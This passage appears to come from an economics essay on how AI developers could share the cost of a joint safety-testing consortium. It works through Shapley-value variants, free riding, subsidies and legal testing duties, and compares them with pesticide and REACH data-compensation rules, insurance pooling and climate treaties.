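Alonso-Meijide and colleagues propose stronger conditions. One compares the worth of a merged group with what its parts could have under different groupings of the other players. In case 2, A has 9 million dollars when B is with C, and B has 9 million when A is with C. The total of 18 million exceeds the 12 million that A and B have as a pair, so the condition fails. The two groupings cannot both occur, but each developer may still consider its own 9 million when deciding whether to join. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues' version of convexity holds only when externalities are negative, so a consortium worried about free riding cannot rely on it.

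### How large voluntary groups become

Countries face the same problem with environmental treaties, because a country that stays out still enjoys cleaner air and no government can force it to join. Coalition Theory Network's *Coalitions and Networks* collects papers by several economists on such cooperation. A common way to test a treaty is to check whether a member would gain by leaving while the rest continue, and whether an outsider would gain by joining.

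A group that passes this test can be very small. In the earlier example of published tests as a public good, total spending of $G$ million dollars is worth $2\sqrt{G}$ million to each developer. If only one consortium can form and it has $s$ members, it spends $s^2$ million. Each member gains $s$ million after paying its share, and each outsider gains $2s$ million. The table assumes that there are ten developers and that they all pay the same amount if each acts alone.

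| Members | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | A member that leaves would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | none outside | 18 |

Only a consortium of two is stable. In a group of three, each member would gain $4 million by leaving and letting the other two pay, but only $3 million by staying. With a consortium of two, the ten developers gain $36 million in total, compared with $100 million if all ten joined. The stable size would still be two if there were twenty developers or four.

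The outcome depends heavily on how much outsiders receive. If they received only half of the members' gross benefit, a developer that left the group of ten would gain 9 million dollars, so it would prefer to stay and gain 10 million.

Doubt about what the others would do can also keep a larger group together. Suppose a member of the ten-developer consortium thinks that, if it left, the other nine would either all continue testing jointly or all test separately. It stays if it thinks the chance that they would continue is about 50 percent or less.

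Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extend their proof to larger groups, but only under a strict condition on players' beliefs. With four players, a coalition must expect to get at most three quarters as much by leaving as it would with three. In the public goods example, a developer is just willing to stay in a group of three if it believes there is a 57 percent chance that the others would continue if it left. In a group of four, it would have to put that chance at about 12 percent or lower to meet the condition. But the developer would stay in the group of four even if it put the chance at 53 percent, so the condition is much stricter than this example requires.

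Actual treaties have attracted far more than two members, but a treaty can have many members who do little. Nearly every country joined the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, yet only industrialised countries accepted binding limits on their emissions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was more successful. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the treaty requires real cuts. It also restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund helps poorer members comply. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals probably helped as well.

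The number of frontier AI developers is small, which may be an advantage. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, simulate a population of 100 people who work in groups and choose whether to follow a voluntary norm for AI research. Following the norm costs a fraction $c$ of a person's resources. If too few people in a group follow it, there is a chance $r$ that everyone in the group loses a fraction $m$ of theirs. A person whose choice decides the outcome gains by following the norm when

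$$rm>c,$$

and everyone else gains by ignoring it. In the simulations, people copy those who do better, and cooperation is likelier in small groups, at low cost and with a high perceived risk of failure.

This logic applies to a consortium if a test needs every developer. It does not apply in case 2, because any two developers can run useful tests, so testing can continue if the third leaves. The simulations also model individuals who imitate one another, whereas a few large companies would calculate and negotiate.

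### Three remedies

A consortium or a government can change the table of worths so that developers are better off joining. The effects on case 2, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Remedy | One developer alone, the other two together | All three together | A, B, C receive if all join | Who gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 24 | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | A, B and C |
| Legal duty to run the full tests | 0 | 24 | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | nobody |
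| Subsidy of 3 if all join | 9 | 27 | 8.5, 9, 9.5 | A |
| Subsidy of 4.5 if all join | 9 | 28.5 | 9, 9.5, 10 | nobody |
| Half of the spillover withheld | 4.5 | 24 | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | nobody |

A legal duty to test, unlike the voluntary pledges in the White House accord, would make developers pay for testing whether or not they joined any agreement. If A had to run the full tests alone, it would spend 12 million dollars to gain 12 million, and could no longer avoid the expense by relying on the findings that B and C publish. Bloch and Gomes's *Contracting with externalities and outside options* supports this approach. In its model, bargaining is efficient, apart from coordination failures, when a player's payoff from opting out does not depend on what the others do, but may be inefficient when it does.

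A stays as long as testing alone would cost it at least as much as its invoice of 4.5 million dollars, so the duty to test need not cost an outsider the full 12 million. The duty fails to keep A in if the law accepts a test that costs less than 4.5 million, or if A can copy B and C's published methods and comply for 3 million.

In case 1, a legal duty to run the full tests would also end the dispute over weights, because A's worth alone would be zero whether B and C were together or apart. A would then pay 4.5 million dollars under all the extended values, compared with 3 million under the MPW value without the duty. A therefore has a reason to oppose such a law, and B and C have a reason to lobby for it.

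A subsidy changes only the grand coalition's worth. In case 2, the extended values split the subsidy equally because every developer is equally necessary to earn it. A subsidy of 3 million dollars therefore raises A's payoff to only 8.5 million, and A still prefers to free ride. That subsidy would be enough if the members set the values aside and took 9 million each, but under the values it has to be 4.5 million. De Clippel and Serrano find the same threshold for case 1, where joining is best for every developer under any monotonic value if the grand coalition is worth more than 28.5 million.

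The subsidy would cost 4.5 million dollars, but A's participation raises the developers' total gain by only 1 million. A government should therefore pay it only if the public also benefits from A's participation, for instance because A's model is then less likely to cause an accident. An all-or-nothing subsidy also lets each member threaten to leave, which would lose the others their share.

Withholding results directly reduces the spillover. A gets $9 million of the $12 million gross benefit without joining, and it would join if that free share were worth at most $7.5 million. B and C could withhold their test suites and detailed fixes and still publish many of their results. But they would have to keep withholding the suites and fixes after A left, and they might not want to if an accident at A would bring stricter rules for the whole industry.

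If every developer joins, they all get the results, so the threat to withhold results does them no harm. But some developers may never join, such as foreign companies that cannot legally take part, and withholding results from them would leave their users less safe. If B and C discovered that a common flaw let models help make a pathogen, keeping it secret to give others a reason to join would defeat the purpose of the tests. It would be more sensible to tell every developer about dangerous flaws immediately and reserve the tools, comparisons between models and help with repairs for members.

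## Fairness objections and rival ways of splitting the bill

A developer could accept every figure in the table of worths and still reject the last premise behind the extended values, that paying by contribution is fair. Makers of pesticides and industrial chemicals have argued for decades about fair payment for safety data that the law requires and several companies can use. Their disputes are a useful guide because companies actually paid.

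### Paying to avoid being shut out

In case 3 of the three-developer example, A loses 3 million dollars if B and C test together without it. Under the externality-free value, which ignores this loss, A pays 4.5 million dollars of the bill. It pays 5 million under the MPW value and 5.5 million under McQuillin's. A contributes the same tests and staff under all three values, and it pays the extra half million or million only because B and C could hurt it. A can therefore reasonably say that it is paying under threat and ask for the externality-free value.

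A model of patents supports A's suspicion that these values reward power. *The private value of a patent* (Jelnov and Tauman, 2009) models an inventor with a patent on a cheaper production method and competing firms that can use it only in a coalition with the inventor. Macho-Stadler and colleagues report that, under the MPW value, as the number of firms grows, the inventor's payoff approaches what the inventor would get in an ordinary market model with all the bargaining power. That may be a fitting reward for an invention, but it is less obviously fitting for a group of developers whose certificate has become indispensable.

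B and C can answer that A is being inconsistent, because the externality-free value also ignores what A would gain from their testing, which is why A would stay out in case 1. The consortium could count spillovers and ignore harms, which would be safe in case 3, where nobody wants to leave under any of the values. But it would then need to know A's gain from better safeguards separately from its lost sales, which outweigh that gain. If the gain were 2 million dollars and nothing else counted, the MPW value would charge A about 4.17 million instead of 5 million, and the members would have two figures to argue about instead of one.

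Whether A's bill is fair depends on why A loses customers. Customers may prefer the joint certificate because they learn more about a model from it, in which case A is facing a better product. But if B and C refuse to certify a model that passes their tests because its maker is not a member, they are using the certificate to raise A's bill. The consortium could prevent this by certifying any model that passes and charging its maker the cost of running the tests. If that removed A's loss, A would pay 4.5 million dollars under all the extended values.

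American pesticide law has produced a real dispute of this kind. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data, and a later applicant can rely on the first company's data instead of repeating the tests. According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021), the first company has exclusive use of the data behind a new active ingredient for ten years after registration. Outside that period, a later applicant may use the data without permission, but must offer to pay if the first company submitted them less than fifteen years ago. If the companies cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it.

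The law gives the arbitrator no formula. In 1983, a panel had to decide what PPG Industries owed Stauffer Chemical for data on butylate, a weedkiller. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, reports the two figures in dispute: about 1.5 million dollars for an equal share of the testing costs, and about 14 million for the panel's valuation of PPG entering the market five years earlier with the data. The panel awarded Stauffer half the testing costs plus a royalty of 15 cents on every pound of butylate that PPG sold from 1983 to 1992. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), PPG argued before the federal district court in Washington that the panel could award only a share of the costs.

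The royalty resembles A's extra payment in case 3, because it charges PPG for what PPG would have lost by being excluded. Companies that own data defend such payments by saying that they waited years for approval, while the later applicant did not have to. The note sides with the later applicants, because Congress wanted to let competitors into the market, and charging them for the benefit of entering works against that aim. This seems right for safety testing too, because a consortium that wants every developer's models tested has little reason to charge a developer for the harm it would suffer if left out.

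### Charging by risk

C pays the least in the three-developer example because the pairs that include C are worth more than the pair without it. If C also has the most dangerous model, the developer that makes testing most necessary pays the least for it. But in the example with nested test suites, C pays $8.5 million of the $12 million because only its model needs the most expensive tests. Splitting the bill by contribution therefore makes the developer of a dangerous model pay more when that model adds to the cost of testing, but it can make the developer pay less when it also employs the best testers.

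Someone who objects to this could propose charging developers in proportion to the harm their models might do. If the expected harms from A, B and C were in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, the developers would pay 2, 4 and 6 million dollars respectively. In case 1, these shares would barely hold the consortium together, since B and C would keep 14 million dollars between them, exactly what they could get as a pair.

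Insurers have long argued about charges of this kind, and *Better Together* (Donahue and Barocas, 2021) describes the two main positions. Under actuarial fairness, people pay according to the cost they are expected to bring to the pool, and under solidarity, everyone pays the same. The usual case for solidarity is that people often cannot help being at high risk, for instance because they can only afford an old car. This argument does not apply to AI developers, because they choose how capable their models are and when to release them. Charging developers by risk would also give them a reason to build safer models.

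Charging members according to risk gives them a reason to prefer weak tests, because the consortium measures risk with the same tests it is paying for. If a test finds that C's model can help someone make a pathogen, C's bill goes up. C's engineers may well have written the tests, so they are in a good position to keep them weak. It would be safer to base the charge on something members can check before testing starts, such as the computing power that went into a model, although this is only a rough guide to danger.

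European chemical law uses a rough guide of this sort. Under the REACH regulation of 2006, companies that make or import more than a ton of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and those that register the same chemical must share the data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) adds that a company has to share the cost only of information it must itself submit. The European Chemicals Agency's guide *Cost sharing between co-registrants with different data requirements* (2017) explains that the information required can depend on how many tons a company handles. Tonnage is a poor measure of how poisonous a chemical is, but it indicates how much of it people might be exposed to.

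If a consortium copied this approach, it would decide in advance which abilities trigger which tests, as in the example with nested suites. The regulation's fallback rule charges each company an equal share of the costs required for its participation. In that example, applying the rule test by test gives the Shapley value. A developer pays more only if its model needs more tests.

Even this rule can give developers a financial reason to want each other's models to be riskier. If A's chat model becomes capable enough to need the cybersecurity tests, A shares their cost, and B and C each save half a million dollars. Donahue and Barocas find the same incentive in insurance pools whose average cost falls as they grow. They prove that any prices that keep everyone in such a pool and exactly cover its costs make members wish that the others were riskier. AI developers have a stronger reason than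 most policyholders to resist this incentive, because an accident at A could bring new regulation for B and C as well.

### Small developers and dues by revenue

A small company that cannot afford its invoice might reasonably ask for dues in proportion to revenue, which many associations charge. If A, B and C had revenues of 1, 4 and 15 billion dollars, A would pay 0.6 million dollars, B 2.4 million and C 9 million. Revenues are listed in company accounts, so the members would not need to estimate what anyone would have gained in a different consortium.

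B and C can reasonably answer that they would be better off without A, since they would keep 12.6 million dollars between them in the full consortium and 14 million as a pair. The members could compromise by dividing half the bill equally and half by revenue. A would then pay 2.3 million, B 3.2 million and C 6.5 million, and all three would have a reason to stay even in case 1. Total revenue is also a poor measure for a company that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud computing, so the members would have to agree on which revenue counts.

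Basing each company's payment on its contribution does not always hurt small companies. A small company with indispensable staff would pay little or nothing, but the rule would hurt one that is easy to replace.

Pesticide makers have had the same dispute over market share instead of revenue. Drexel and Syngenta divided the cost of Syngenta's data on the weedkiller atrazine by market share after an arbitration, according to the law firm Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*. Griffin, which had relied on 118 of Cheminova's studies to register products containing the insecticide malathion, asked another panel to reduce its payment, arguing that its market share was smaller. The panel instead divided the costs almost equally and ordered Griffin to pay $13.26 million plus interest, according to the District Court, District of Columbia's *Cheminova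 A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002). It reasoned that costs should depend on the opportunity to compete in a market, not on a company's actual sales.

The panel's argument is persuasive if the data give companies access to the market, because that access is equally useful to every company that has it. The argument is less persuasive if a company is too small to use it. In AI, revenue can also change so quickly that last year's accounts are a poor predictor of who will benefit from this year's tests.

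Splitting costs by sales also leaves open what a company owes after it leaves the market. Albaugh, which sold atrazine under Drexel's registration, had promised to pay half of Drexel's future payments to Syngenta. When Drexel heard that Albaugh might leave, it quickly paid Syngenta $1.5 million and billed Albaugh for half. Albaugh ended the contract at once. In 2016, an appeals court held Albaugh responsible for half of that payment but not for Drexel's three later payments. Under the stricter European rules, a company that has stopped making a chemical may still have to share the cost of a later official evaluation. A testing consortium would need a similar clause, or members could leave just before an expensive round of tests.

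The Commission's regulation is also meant to help small companies without charging them less for being small. According to its preamble, data sharing had fallen short of expectations, and small and medium-sized companies had suffered most. To make the bill easier to check, the regulation requires companies to list and justify the cost of each item and keep yearly records for at least twelve years. ECHA also lets companies set different prices for different rights, so a company that only needs to refer to a study can pay less than one that wants to own part of it. A small AI developer could likewise pay to have its model tested without buying a share of the test suite.

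### The public as a missing player

The people who gain most from safety tests may be those an untested model would harm, but they have no entry in the table of worths. They could pay through taxes, as they already do for government testing bodies, or be added as a fourth player, with their payment set by the extended values.

Suppose the public gains 12 million dollars if all three developers test together, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that there are no externalities among the developers, so they would pay 4.5, 4 and 3.5 million dollars without the public's help. The public can still free ride, because it benefits from joint testing whether or not it has paid. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the three developers being together when the public stands alone, and $g$ is the public's gain, the public keeps

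$$\frac{(1+\alpha)g}{4}$$

and pays the rest. The formula averages two situations that each have a weight of one quarter. If the public is alone, it expects $\alpha g$, and if it joins the three developers last, it adds $g$. The weight $\alpha$ is 0 under the externality-free value, 1/3 under the MPW value and 1 under McQuillin's. The payments, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Value | The public pays | A, B and C pay |
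|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 9 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| MPW | 8 | 1.83, 1.33, 0.83 |
| McQuillin | 6 | 2.5, 2, 1.5 |

Under the MPW value, the public contributes less when the developers are more likely to test together anyway. That is sensible, but the results are absurd when the stakes are high. If joint testing saved the public $1 billion in accident losses, the public would have to pay about $667 million for tests that cost $12 million. The developers would keep the difference as a reward for not causing accidents.

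This happens because the table is based on the assumption that developers may release untested models. If the law required the tests, the public would have its 12 million dollars however the developers grouped themselves, and under every value it would keep the whole amount and pay nothing. Whether the public should pay therefore depends on who has which rights, which no table of worths can settle. People generally expect a factory to pay for its own smoke filters, and there seems to be little reason to expect less of an AI company.

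Public funding is easier to justify when the tests are useful to everyone. In pesticide regulation, any applicant may cite a government-produced study without permission or an offer to pay. If taxpayers funded a basic suite of tests for dangerous abilities, every developer could use it, including foreign companies and those too small to join a consortium. Free riding would also end, because with the whole bill paid, each developer in case 2 would gain 12 million dollars by joining and only 9 million by staying out.

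The drawback of public funding is that profitable companies would receive something they could afford to buy. When Griffin suggested that Cheminova could seek its money from the federal government, the court objected that Griffin would then "enjoy a free ride at the public's expense." Under a reasonable division, the public would pay for tests that any developer can use, and each developer would pay for tests that only its own models need.

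### Equal shares and a calculation few can check

A finance director billed 4.75 million dollars under the MPW value will want to know how the figure was calculated. It is an average over many hypothetical departures and relies on estimates for groups that never existed, so a small error could go unnoticed for years. The obvious alternative is to charge each developer 4 million dollars, which anyone can check.

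Equal shares are surprisingly accurate in the three-developer example. Without externalities, each developer's bill is within half a million dollars of its Shapley share, and the experts who estimate the worths could easily be wrong by more than that. In case 1, equal shares differ from the MPW value by at most 1 million dollars, but the difference matters more because A would pay 4 million and do better by staying out.

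Donahue and Barocas give another reason to take equal shares seriously. In their insurance model, a person $i$ loses an amount $V$ with probability $r_i$, and the insurer must collect

$$V\left(\sum_i r_i+b\sqrt{\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)}\right).$$

The first sum covers the expected losses. The square root is a safety margin for bad years, and $b$ depends on how often the insurer is allowed to run short. The margin per person shrinks as the pool grows, so a cautious driver can gain from sharing a pool with a reckless one.

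For example, let $V$ be 10,000 dollars and let $b$ be 2, which limits the chance of a shortfall to about 2 percent. A hundred people with a 10 percent risk would pay 1,600 dollars each in a pool of their own, and a hundred with an 11 percent risk would pay 1,726 dollars. In a joint pool with equal premiums, everyone would pay 1,483 dollars. But if the second group's risk were 15 percent, the equal premium would be 1,716 dollars and the first group would leave. Equal shares can thus benefit everyone as long as the members are fairly similar.

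AI developers may not be similar enough for an equal split. With the nested suites, A would pay 4 million dollars for a basic suite that it could build alone for 3 million. An equal split also depends on how the consortium counts its members. If B and C merged, they would together owe 6 million dollars instead of 8 million, and A's bill would rise from 4 million to 6 million even though the tests were the same.

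The European rules limit equal shares to costs that all the payers have in common. ECHA's *Sharing the costs of an individual study* (2017) suggests that companies could co-own a study and split its cost equally. ECHA also accepts an equal split of general administrative costs, whatever a company's tonnage. When another company joins, the earlier ones receive a refund. If three developers had paid 4 million dollars each for a suite and a fourth needed all of it, the fourth would pay 3 million and the others would each get 1 million back. Refunds therefore account for developers that join late, which the extended values do only if the consortium recalculates the whole table.

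Even simple rules can lead to expensive disputes. The arbitration between Cheminova and Griffin divided the documented costs almost equally, but it took about eighteen months, with eleven days of hearings and sixteen witnesses. Congress had taken such decisions away from the EPA partly because the agency lacked the expertise to set a price.

Some variants of the Shapley value are also easier to explain. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan propose one, the agreeable allocation, for companies that share security costs. It is quick to compute, and companies can carry it out through separate agreements with their direct partners, without a central fund. But it does not always exist. When all companies have the same costs, clusters in which many of them deal with one another can prevent it from existing, and a few large AI developers that all cooperate may form such a cluster.

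The same paper finds that openness can make cooperation harder. When companies know only their own costs and cannot see what the others do, the cost can always be divided so that all of them want to cooperate. When they can observe one another's precautions, some may prefer to benefit without paying, and there may be no division that keeps everyone in. Members of a testing consortium should be able to check their invoices, but they do not need to tell outsiders which flaws they have already fixed.

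### Paying for tests that already exist

Some members of a consortium will usually have built tests before it forms. If B and C have already built some of the tests, the consortium must decide what A owes them for access. Dehez and Tellone (2008), in *Data games*, worked out the Shapley value for this situation after hearing about the problem that REACH created for chemical companies. They define a coalition's cost as what it would spend to reproduce the data that none of its members owns. The grand coalition owns all the data, so its cost is zero and any payments between members sum to zero.

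Take a single test that would cost $d$ dollars to reproduce and that $t$ of the $n$ developers own. Imagine them entering a room in random order. Whoever enters first owes $d$ for the test, and the first owner to enter receives $d$. Each developer has a chance of $1/n$ of entering first, and each owner has a chance of $1/t$ of being the first owner. Adding up all the tests, developer $i$ pays

$$y_i=\frac{d_0}{n}-\sum_{h\in M_i}\frac{d_h}{t_h},$$

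where $d_0$ is the cost of reproducing all the tests, $M_i$ is the set of tests that $i$ already owns, $d_h$ is the cost of reproducing test $h$, and $t_h$ is the number of its owners. Béal and Deschamps (2014), in *On compensation schemes for data sharing within the european REACH legislation*, describe this as a common fund. Everyone pays in the same amount, and the fund then divides the cost of each item equally among its owners.

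Suppose the basic tests would cost 3 million dollars to reproduce, the cybersecurity tests another 3 million and the expert trials 6 million. A owns none of them, B owns basic tests and the cybersecurity tests, and C owns basic tests and the expert trials. Each developer puts 4 million into the fund, a third of the total. B takes out 1.5 million for the basic tests and 3 million for the cybersecurity tests, while C takes out 1.5 million for the basic tests and 6 million for the expert trials. An accountant could easily check that, on net, A pays 4 million, B receives half a million and C receives 3.5 million.

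Competition between owners would produce a different result. If B and C both own a test, each can undercut the other until A pays nothing for it. Béal and Deschamps show that this reasoning leads to the core. The Shapley value follows from the principle that the price of a test to someone who lacks it should not depend on how many others own it.

Dehez and Tellone think the core is often unfair here. Suppose C owns a whole suite worth 12 million dollars, B owns the same suite except for one test worth 1 million, and A owns nothing. In the core, only C can receive anything, and at most 1 million, even though A gets access to the whole suite. Under the Shapley value, A pays 4 million, B receives 1.5 million and C receives 2.5 million. C receives 1 million more than B, which is the cost of the test B lacks, and A pays a third of the suite's cost, as it would have if the three had built the suite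 together.

The formula is simple, but developers can still dispute the costs that go into it. Dehez and Tellone regard agreeing on these costs as the hardest part, because a developer pays less, or receives more, when the tests it owns have a higher value. They use the present cost of reproducing the data, which may differ greatly from what the owner spent. ECHA instead regards data sharing as a way to share actual costs, which invoices can prove, and not as a way to earn a profit. The choice could matter a great deal for AI tests. If a model can now write in a day a test that took engineers a month, reproducing the test costs far less than the amount on the original invoice.

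Data games also assume that the owners can keep others from using their data. They assign one cost to each coalition, whatever the outsiders do, so they cannot represent a flaw that B and C discover and publish. Pesticide law deals with part of this problem by making later applicants pay for the data they rely on, even if they never joined the testing. If an AI law did the same, A would owe B and C for using their results to meet a legal requirement. In case 2, a charge of 1.5 million dollars would cut the benefit of staying out from 9 million to 7.5 million, which is what A receives as a member under the extended values.

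### Whether anyone has paid by these values

Economists have applied the extended values to several real problems, but in the three best-known applications there is no sign that anyone used them to split a bill. Jelnov and Tauman's patent study is purely theoretical. The other two studies start from actual fisheries and emissions.

Liu, Lindroos and Sandal (2016), in *Sharing a Fish Stock When Distribution and Harvest Costs are Density Dependent*, apply the externality-free value to the Norwegian herring fishery. When the stock is low enough, Norway becomes its sole owner, so the value of an agreement depends on how many fish are left. According to Macho-Stadler and colleagues, a stable agreement among all the fishing countries becomes more likely the more those countries differ in efficiency. Negotiations over shared fish stocks have relied on simpler rules, such as the share of the stock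 found in each country's waters, and agreements have broken down when the fish moved.

Macho-Stadler and colleagues calculated these MPW payoffs in the climate study, shown beside each region's payoff if all six acted separately.

| Region | Acting separately | MPW value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78.352 | 78.692 | 0.340 |
| Japan | 42.909 | 43.070 | 0.161 |
| European Union | 102.729 | 103.203 | 0.474 |
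| China | 9.140 | 9.293 | 0.153 |
| Former Soviet Union | 23.793 | 23.933 | 0.140 |
| Rest of the world | 81.134 | 81.639 | 0.505 |

Every region gains a little, but the rule does not separately adjust for who caused the problem. A country that believes polluters should pay would object to being treated the same way as the largest polluter, just as A might object to C's low bill for testing. Macho-Stadler and colleagues propose the figures as something an international court or a group of countries could use in arbitration. They acknowledge that the calculation assumes complete information and does not account for countries trying to manipulate it.

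Where companies did pay, the amounts were based on market shares, nearly equal shares or, in Stauffer's case, half the cost plus a royalty. None of these methods requires estimating what each group of companies would gain under every grouping of the others. Under the chemical and pesticide rules, a company that refused to pay could also lose the right to sell its product, an advantage that a voluntary testing consortium lacks.

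The table compares the main rules. It uses case 1 for free riding because no division of the bill works in case 2 without outside money.

| Rule | Needs few numbers? | Follows contribution? | Counters free riding in case 1? | Follows risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free value | No, 63 worths for six developers | Yes, but ignores effects of outsiders' grouping | No, A would leave | Only if risk raises testing costs |
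| MPW value | No, 674 worths for six developers | Yes | Yes, but only just | Only if risk raises testing costs |
| McQuillin value | No, 63 worths for six developers | Yes | No, B and C would exclude A | Only if risk raises testing costs |
| Equal shares | Yes, the bill and the number of members | No | No, A would leave | No |
| Equal shares of each test among those that need it | Yes, a cost for each test | For costs, but not for skills | Not unless the law requires the tests | Partly, if riskier models need more tests |
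| Data game formula | Fairly few, a cost and a list of owners for each test | Yes, for tests that already exist | Not if the results are public | No |
| Dues by revenue | Yes, the bill and company accounts | No | No, B and C would exclude A at the revenues above | No |
| Charge by risk | Few, but they are hard to measure | No | Yes, but only just, at the ratio above | Yes |
| Full public funding | Yes, only the bill | No | Yes | No |
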